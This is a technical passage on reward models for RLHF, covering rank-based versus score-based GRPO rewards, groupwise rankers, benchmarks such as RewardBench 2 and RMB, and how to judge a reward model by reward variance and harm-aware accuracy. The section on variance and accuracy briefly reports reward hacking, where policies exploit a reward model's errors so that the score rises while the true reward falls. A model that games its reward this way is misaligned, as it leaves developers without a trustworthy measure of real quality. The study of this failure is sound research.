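Ranks can help when the gaps between a reward model's scores are misleading. Suppose the four answers about the blue sky should score 3, 2, 0 and −1, as in the first GRPO example, but the reward model overrates A and gives it 12 (second row of the table). The group's mean rises to 3.25, which is above B's score of 2, so training now makes B less likely even though it is correct. The error doesn't change the ranks. By the same calculation as before, a step achieves 86% of the possible gain with the distorted scores and 99% with the ranks.

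As A's score grows further, the advantages approach those of a best-only label, 1.73 for A and −0.58 for the rest. In a group of eight, one outlying score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, while the top rank always gets 1.53. Ranks limit the effect of an outlier but don't correct a wrong order, so if the reward model gives the score of 12 to the non-answer instead, the non-answer still gets the largest advantage.

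*From Absolute to Relative* argues against scores more generally because Bradley-Terry training can push them apart without limit, whereas rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. Scores can grow apart without limit only if the labels never conflict, and the cap on variance matters little in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. Ranks help by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, not by shrinking the scale.

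*RRC* sets a stricter requirement, that rewards preserve both the order of the responses and the relative gaps between them. The paper argues that counting wins does this, because a much better response beats more rivals. But within one group, a consistent judge always produces the same evenly spaced win counts, however close the responses are, so the counts don't reflect the gaps.

Asking the judge about each pair several times and averaging the results can restore the gaps between scores, if the judge is unsure about close pairs. Suppose the judge splits its votes evenly among the three good responses in the table's first row and always puts the fourth last. The average number of wins is then 2, 2, 2 and 0, which gives advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, almost exactly the same as those from the scores. Taking the majority verdict for each pair, as *RRC* does,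 discards this information.

### Groups with nothing to choose between

With right-or-wrong rewards, the policy learns only from groups that mix correct and wrong responses, and *From Absolute to Relative* reports that fewer than 40% of groups were mixed late in training. Finer scoring only postpones the problem, because a fixed rubric distinguishes between fewer responses as the policy learns to satisfy it (*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, 2026).

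A ranking without ties gives every group the same set of advantages, as the third row of the table shows. This is useful if one correct answer is better argued than another. If they are equally good, their order is random, and the policy still gets a full-size update in a random direction. Such updates cancel on average but add noise, which is another reason to allow ties.

The same property means that rank rewards can't show whether the policy is improving. Their average is 0.5 whether the four responses are all non-answers or all excellent explanations. A given response may outrank six of seven others early in training but only two later. *Learning to Present* (2026), a study of training a model to make slides, notes that GRPO's advantages always average zero too. But a developer who uses a scalar reward model can still plot its raw scores over time, while one who uses ranks needs a separate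 measure of progress, such as fixed anchors or a test set.

*Learning to Present* also points out that using ranks instead of scores makes no difference when each prompt has two responses. GRPO's advantages are then always +1 and −1, so it discards the size of the gap between the scores even when they are exact.

### One reward model, with and without its gaps

The cleanest test keeps the same reward model and changes only the advantages. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained to write summaries and chat responses in groups of eight responses. It compared standard GRPO with a version that gave the highest-scoring response an advantage of +2, the lowest −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between.

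GPT-5 compared the two versions' responses at matching points in training. The policy trained on ranks usually won 50% to 60% of the comparisons. At the last step, its win rate averaged 54% across both tasks, all three sizes and three sampling temperatures. The policy also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

Part of that speed may come from larger advantages rather than from the use of ranks. With eight responses, the squares of the rank-based advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 in GRPO, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the gradients larger. Since the KL penalty stays the same, the effect is like lowering β by 24%, and the policy trained on ranks did drift from the reference model faster. Dividing its advantages by 1.31 would have made the comparison fair. The experiment shows that a policy can learn these tasks without the gaps between scores,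 but it is weaker evidence that discarding them helps.

### Ranking four responses at a time

*From Absolute to Relative* replaces both the scalar model and its scores. Its groupwise ranker, the Ranking Reward Model, is a language model with a classifier on top that picks one of the 24 possible orders for four responses. The method splits a group of eight responses into two sets of four and ranks each set. The ranker never compares responses from different sets, so the best response in a weak set starts with the same rank as the best in a strong set.

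On tasks with checkable answers, the method then re-sorts the whole group. It puts every correct response above every incorrect one, and shorter correct responses above longer ones, comparing length in steps of 2,048 tokens. A correct response of 1,500 tokens therefore outranks a correct one of 3,500, regardless of the ranker's order. That order matters only among correct responses of similar length and among incorrect ones.

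There are two formulas for the reward. Pure Relative Reward is the linear map above, and is meant for tasks that no program can check. Hybrid Relative Reward adds a small bonus to the 1 or 0 for correctness:

reward = correctness + τ · tanh( G / rank − 1 )

Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, the bonus can't exceed τ, which the researchers set to 0.1. In a group of eight, the bonuses from first to last are about 0.100, 0.100, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. First and second place get almost the same bonus, and the largest steps are in the middle of the ranking, although the paper describes the formula as a strong boost for top-ranked responses.

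A wrong response can't outscore a correct one, because the bonus is at most 0.1. In a group of eight correct responses, however, the rewards differ only by these bonuses, and GRPO magnifies the differences when it divides by the standard deviation. The advantages then range from 1.12 to −1.58, and training would make four correct answers less likely.

The method prevents this by clipping the advantages of correct responses at a minimum of −0.001 and those of wrong responses at a maximum of 0.001. In the all-correct group, the top four responses keep their advantages and the bottom four have almost no effect. In an all-wrong group, training makes the worst attempts less likely and barely changes the probability of the better ones.

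The size of a rank reward matters whenever a developer adds it to another reward. *RRC* gives 0.1 per win and, for policies that reason before answering, adds 1 for a correctly formatted response. Results were stable with rewards per win from 0.05 to 0.5 but got worse above 1, probably because seven wins are then worth more than seven times the format reward.

*From Absolute to Relative* tested both formulas on two reasoning models. The figures are average accuracies over eight maths benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles:

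| Method | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, logic | 8B, maths | 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| DAPO, which drops unanimous groups | 54.0% | 17.6% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Pure Relative Reward | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| Hybrid Relative Reward | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |

The hybrid formula beats GRPO and DAPO in every comparison, but the ranker may contribute little to the improvement. In a separate test on four maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the full method 38.0%. A version that put correct responses above incorrect ones and ordered the rest at random averaged 37.5%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't require a ranker. With clipping, even a random order reinforces some responses in an all-correct group and penalises hardly any, which may explain this result.

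The benefit also depends on group size. With eight responses per prompt, the method averaged 55.3% on maths and GRPO 54.3%, but with 16 both averaged 55.4%. According to the paper, the responses in larger groups are less often all right or all wrong, so right-or-wrong rewards leave fewer groups without a training signal. A developer could therefore sample more responses instead of training a ranker, although generating them takes more compute.

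### Two effects on writing

For writing, where no program can check the answer, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and scored it on WritingBench, which covers six kinds of writing. The fine-tuned policy scored 70.90 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Using scores | Using ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar model | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, 8B scalar model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
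| Ranking Reward Model | – | 81.33 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of discarding the gaps, because each row uses the same reward model on both sides of the comparison. The gains are small, at 0.76 and 1.59 points, but all six kinds of writing improved with both reward models, which fits the modest advantage in *GOPO*.

The Ranking Reward Model's much larger lead, 6.62 points over the better scalar model, must have another cause, since both policies trained on ranks. Reading four responses together may have helped. But the ranker also learned from different data, rankings of responses that models of various sizes wrote to 10,000 prompts, and those data may suit the task better. Training a scalar model on the same rankings would have separated the two explanations. The GRRM paper made that comparison for translation and found the scalar model just as accurate as the ranker on ordinary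 texts.

### Learning the gaps from comparisons

Instead of discarding unreliable gaps, one can try to measure them better. Annotators often use rating scales inconsistently, so Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask only which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might decide that the explanation of the blue sky (A) beats the non-answer (D) more clearly than one answer about tax law, E, beats another, F. This implies

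r_A − r_D > r_E − r_F

The gap in the weaker preference then becomes a margin that the stronger one has to exceed. The loss is

−log σ( (r_A − r_D) − (r_E − r_F) )

Training treats the second gap as a fixed number because it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the annotator's preference between E and F. If the gaps are 1 and 0.5, the gradient that widens the first gap has magnitude 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38, compared with 0.27 without the margin. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so the labels also contain some information that ordinary comparisons lack about how much a better answer matters on one prompt compared with another.

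Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea in DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. They used a 3-billion-parameter policy and measured how often a reward model preferred its responses to those of ordinary DPO:

| Source of the labels | Margins from score differences | Margins from preferences over preferences |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's scores | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1, on 5,000 preferences | 56.9% | 62.2% |

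In the first row, the new labels contain less information than the scores they come from, yet the policy does at least as well. The 1.1-point difference is within the margin of error. In the second row, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger, while the comparison method still took its margins from UltraFeedback's scores. The 5.3-point lead is more convincing, although correcting for length on AlpacaEval reduced it to 0.7 points, also within the margin of error.

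Pairing the preferences at random gave the win rates above. Comparing each preference with two weaker ones instead raised accuracy on held-out preferences from about 71% to 80%, but lowered the win rate to 57.8%. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, so the gain came from training more on weak preferences, not from learning their strength. The model became more accurate on close pairs but less accurate on clear ones.

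These results come only from DPO, so they don't show that the margins would help a reward model used with GRPO. Simpler margins have a mixed record in reward models, since Meta dropped them for Llama 3. A developer who adopts them should also train the policy on the scores, because converting the scores to ranks would discard the learned gaps between them.

### Comparing failed attempts

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep some information about the gaps between scores while using a program to determine success. Their policy is an agent that fixes software bugs, earning 1 if its fix passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

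Behavioral Self-Rewarding has the policy compare pairs of its own failed attempts at the same bug. For each pair, the policy picks the attempt that made more progress and labels the preference slight, clear or strong. A Bradley-Terry model turns these labels into scores, with a strong preference counting three times as much as a slight one. The method then standardises the scores, ignores attempts within half a standard deviation of the mean, and converts the rest into bonuses between −0.15 and 0.15. Every successful attempt still earns 1, so successes always score higher than failures.

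Ignoring the middle avoids strong updates based on tiny differences, but if only one attempt remains, its bonus is zero because the method centres bonuses on the average of the attempts it keeps. Seven equally poor attempts and one much better one would therefore give no signal. Strength labels also make no difference if only two attempts failed, because standardising two scores always gives the same result.

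The bonuses stay small because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, so it would magnify the bonuses in a group where every attempt failed, as it magnifies those in *From Absolute to Relative*.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the method raised the share of issues fixed in all three settings:

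| Policy | Training steps | Tests only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The comparisons made training about 20% slower, but the 14-billion-parameter policy did better after 270 steps with them than after 400 without. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the order itself seems to matter here, unlike in the maths experiment with random rankings. Comparing successful attempts as well gave 33.1%, no better than comparing failures alone.

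The policy sees the correct fix when it judges its attempts, though not when it makes them. Some of the gain may come from this extra information, which training on tests alone doesn't use. It is also unclear whether recording gaps helps, because no experiment removes the strength labels. Removing the rule that ignores near-average attempts, along with the smoothing around it, lowered the result from 33.2% to 32.0%, but repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by about as much.

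## How can one tell whether a reward model ranks well enough?

Training on scores and training on ranks both go wrong if the reward model puts responses in the wrong order, so developers want to check the order before training. The usual check is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model ranks the preferred response above all the others. With two responses per item, this is called pairwise accuracy, and random guessing gets 50%. With four, it is a best-of-four test, and guessing gets 25%. Both tests need only a label for the best response in each item.

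Rank correlation covers the whole order but needs a full ranking to compare with. The most common version, Spearman's coefficient, is

1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n (n² − 1) )

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and assess what it writes. This is also the most expensive test, and the result depends on everything else about the training run.

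These tests can disagree. Suppose the correct order of the four answers about the blue sky is A, B, C, D, with the true rewards used earlier (0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1). One reward model orders them A, D, C, B, and another orders them B, A, C, D:

| Test | A, D, C, B | B, A, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | Pass | Fail |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.2 | 0.8 |
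| True reward of the response that best-of-4 returns | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of the possible gain from one small training step on ranks | 11% | 85% |

The first model passes the best-of-four test even though it ranks the other three answers in reverse order. On this prompt, it is the better model for best-of-N but much worse for GRPO, where it would reinforce the non-answer and suppress the correct mention of Rayleigh scattering. A test item containing only B, C and D would expose the problem. The last row assumes, as before, that the four answers are equally likely.

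### One right answer against three wrong ones

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Except in the last category, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. The highest average in the paper is 84.1%, from an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, but that model scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

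A high score doesn't show that a reward model can order several acceptable responses, because the losing responses contain definite faults. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size did far worse at picking the best response on *RMGAP*.

The category with several right answers comes closer to testing a whole order, although it is small. One of its prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose it gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. The order is acceptable, but green is closer to brown than to red. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, green would score below the mean of 2.67, so training would make it less likely although it is correct. With a score of 4, green would be closer to red and above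 the new mean of 3.33.

To test whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, the researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, all written by the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The prompts came from seven existing tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' average benchmark scores and average best-of-16 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

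That is a strong result, though it may not hold in every setting. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got most of their 16 attempts right, which left little difference between the attempts for the reward models to rank. The 113 reward models also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among a few good models.

The link to RLHF was much weaker. The researchers used PPO to train the same policy with 17 of the reward models. The policy and 14 of these reward models came from the Tulu 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The other three started from Meta's own instruction-tuned version of that model.

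| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, preference data from other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Same family, deliberately bad labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

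The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The three reward models built on Meta's version had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet they barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2. When the three with bad labels are left out, the benchmark score correlates at 0.66 with the best-of-16 result and at −0.72 with the PPO result. The negative correlation arises mainly because the mismatched reward models happened to score highest, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

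A benchmark like this can therefore rule out a bad reward model for PPO, but it can't show which decent one is best. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the published model. This seems sensible, but the evidence about shared lineage comes from a single policy and three mismatched reward models. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap, and the experiments don't establish its cause.

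### Lists of responses and personal tastes

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on both pairs and lists of responses to the same real-world prompts. Each list has a winner and at least two losers, and a model passes only if it ranks the winner above all the losers. Accuracy was 16 to 22 points lower on lists than on pairs, depending on the type of model and on whether the test concerned helpfulness or harmlessness.

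For helpfulness, the harder test ranked the models much as the easier one did, with a correlation of 0.93, but for harmlessness the correlation was only 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 76% of the harmlessness pairs correctly but passed only 52% of the lists, while GPT-4o scored 81% and 68%. The best scalar model overall, Starling-RM-34B, was trained on rankings of several responses, but it was also the largest scalar model in the comparison, so its lead is only weak evidence for training on rankings.

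Zhou and colleagues then had scalar reward models choose among five responses and scored the chosen responses on outside benchmarks. RMB's rankings of the reward models correlated positively with these results, and its lists generally predicted them better than its pairs did. The original RewardBench predicted them poorly. But RMB's leaderboard has only eight scalar models, so a Spearman coefficient has to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for this purpose.

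*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good responses suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, one response follows the user's known wishes and the other deliberately avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic.

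The researchers also used six scalar reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, with a policy of only half a billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final result was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personalised preferences had lower correlations, at most 0.09 and 0.14. The paper describes its correlation as strong, but a random ordering of six models would correlate at least as well about 33% of the time for best-of-N and 25% of the time for PPO. The main tests withheld each user's history from the reward models, so accuracy partly measures how closely a user's wishes match everyone else's.

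### A perfect order that teaches slowly

A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-N performance better than it predicts reinforcement learning performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. In best-of-N, only the reward model's ordering of the responses matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the response with the highest true reward from the N that the policy writes.

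In policy gradient training, the reward model must also separate the responses that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over responses y sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random samples:

Var(r) = ½ E[ ( r(y) − r(y′) )² ]

Suppose a reward model keeps the order of the four blue-sky answers but shrinks the gaps between their scores a hundredfold, giving 0.509, 0.507, 0.504 and 0.501. Its accuracy is still 100%, but each answer's distance from the average is 100 times smaller, and so is the gradient. Without a KL penalty or any rescaling of the rewards, training takes 100 times as long.

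If every gap between scores shrinks equally, a developer can easily undo it. It is harder to fix a reward model that puts a wide gap between sensible text and gibberish but almost none between responses A and B. If the policy never writes gibberish, the wide gap doesn't help, and the reward variance is low whatever the overall scale of the scores.

The main theorem gives a minimum training time. If V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, then raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes a time at least proportional to

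V^(−1/3)

Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The proof shows that a low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token in the usual way. It assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, which would require averaging over every possible response.

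Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model scores a single good response far above all the others. The proof uses a simpler tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response.

A reward that singles out one response and ties the rest is in effect a best-only label, and the paper's definition of accuracy counts a tie as an error whenever the true rewards differ. With M possible responses, such a reward can order at most 2/M of all pairs correctly, which is half when M is 4 and almost none when M is the number of texts a language model could write. The theorem therefore shows that a large gap in the right place can matter more than the order of the other responses, but it doesn't show that a scrambled order is harmless.

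Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, because the same reward model can have high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another. This may help explain why lineage mattered in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, although they didn't measure reward variance.

Standard GRPO weakens the argument somewhat because it divides by the standard deviation, which restores full-size updates even when the gaps are tiny. This step also enlarges any errors the reward model makes, and the theorems don't cover it.

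### Was it the variance or the accuracy?

For their experiments, the researchers treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs with different shares of responses from the policy itself, filling the rest from UltraFeedback. They also built an artificial one by taking the true reward and squeezing its gaps without changing the order. The table omits two of the five trained models, which fall between the others:

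| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with a learned reward model could work better than training with the true reward. With longer training, progress under the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy exploited their errors.

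Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. However, much of the difference between variance and accuracy comes from the artificial model. The two measures rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from those five which property led to larger gains.

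The experiment gives clearer evidence that accuracy should be measured on the policy's own responses. The model trained without any of those responses was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's responses. Reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while its true reward falls.

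High variance isn't enough either. In a test of four public reward models, scores from the one with the highest variance rose the most, but that model was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise accordingly. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to drift less from the starting policy in reaching a given true reward, which a test of speed alone would miss.

### Errors that do no harm

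Ordering errors also differ in how much they affect training, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which ones matter. Their theory considers a single prompt and a linear softmax policy. Each response y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp( φ(y) · θ ), where training adjusts only the weights θ. The theory also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In the simplest case, the features of different responses don't overlap, and the exponent φ(y) · θ, known as the logit, changes at the rate

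π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

A response's probability therefore rises quickly only if the response is already fairly likely and its reward is above average. So two kinds of error are usually harmless. If a bad response's reward is wrong but still below average, training still lowers the response's probability. If a response is very unlikely at the start, the factor π(y) is tiny, and a wrong reward for it hardly affects training for a long time.

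Other errors can help. Suppose the policy answers the blue-sky prompt with the full explanation (A) 1% of the time, the bare mention of Rayleigh scattering (B) 30% of the time, and something bad the other 69%. Let the true rewards be 1 for A, 0.8 for B and −1 for the rest, as in the paper's simulations. The average reward is −0.44, so A's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and B's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. As B becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.8. A is then still rare and its reward is only 0.2 above the average, so training stalls with the policy writing B.

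Suppose the reward model wrongly gives B −1 as well. The average is then −0.98, A is the only response above it, and probability moves straight to A. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if A is rare enough at the start. The same mechanism makes a different error harmful. If the reward model gives a middling reward to a bad but likely response, the policy can stall there, even though the best response still ranks first.

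The earlier argument that best-only rewards waste information by treating B as a failure assumed that all four answers were equally likely and looked at one small step. Here A is rare and the goal is to reach it eventually, which explains the apparent conflict between the two conclusions. Because A and B share the correct physics, a real policy that learns to write B may also become more likely to write A. The paper proves that a middling response need not block the best one if their features are similar, and that the delay gets worse if their features are opposed. A developer would have to know a lot about the policy to introduce a helpful error on purpose.

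In an experiment with checkable rewards, partial credit sometimes helped training and sometimes hurt it. The experiment used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while it learned both when only full success was rewarded. But in some other cases with one easy constraint, the policy learned both with partial credit and failed to with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

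### Counting only the harmful errors

Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a test they call harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an item as wrong if any losing response scores at least as high as the preferred one. The harm-aware version counts it as wrong only if a losing response also scores at least as high as the policy's average response to that prompt. An item with preferred response y⁺ and losing responses y⁻ therefore passes if

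max r(y⁻) < max( r(y⁺), average reward )

Suppose the label prefers B to C, and the reward model gives B 0.3, C 0.4 and the policy's average response 0.5. The pair is in the wrong order, but it passes because training would push both responses down. That is right for C, but if B is a good answer, pushing it down is a mistake that this measure does not count.

The researchers trained four policies of one to three billion parameters with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the true reward again. The gain in true reward usually correlated better with harm-aware accuracy than with ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to a better policy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman coefficient needs to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Giving more weight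 to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

The choice of test items also mattered, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. No accuracy score tested so far predicts the results well enough to replace a training run.

### What to measure for each use

To test a reward model for best-of-N, a developer should draw N responses per prompt from the policy that users will get, using the same N as in deployment, and have people or a reliable checker rate them. The most useful measure is how good the reward model's pick is compared with a random pick and the best response available. In the opening example, the reward model that put B first failed the best-of-four test but achieved 47% of the possible improvement over a random pick. With 200 prompts, an accuracy of 70% has a standard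 error of about three points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

If the reward model only labels which of two responses is preferred, for example to make training data for DPO, pairwise accuracy is the right measure. The two responses in each test pair should be as close in quality as those in the pairs the model will label.

For GRPO, the test should use whole groups of rollouts with trusted ratings for every response. The correlation between those ratings and the reward model's advantages shows how closely one update would follow the trusted ratings. It was 0.11 and 0.85 for the two models in the opening example. If training computes advantages from ranks, the test should too. It also helps to count the responses that the reward model puts on the wrong side of the group's mean. A developer who worries most about rare dangerous answers should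 separately count how often such an answer scores above the mean.

The spread of scores should be checked separately. If the reward model separates equally good responses about as widely as good ones from bad ones, GRPO will train largely on noise. All of these measurements describe one policy at one moment, so they need to be repeated as training changes what the policy writes.

The last step is to train a policy briefly with each of the two or three best reward models, preferably including one built from the same starting model as the policy. People or a judge not involved in the training should compare the resulting policies at similar KL divergence from the reference model, because a policy that has merely moved further from it may look better early on and worse later. Repeating each run with a different random seed shows whether policies trained with different reward models differ more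 than policies trained with the same one.
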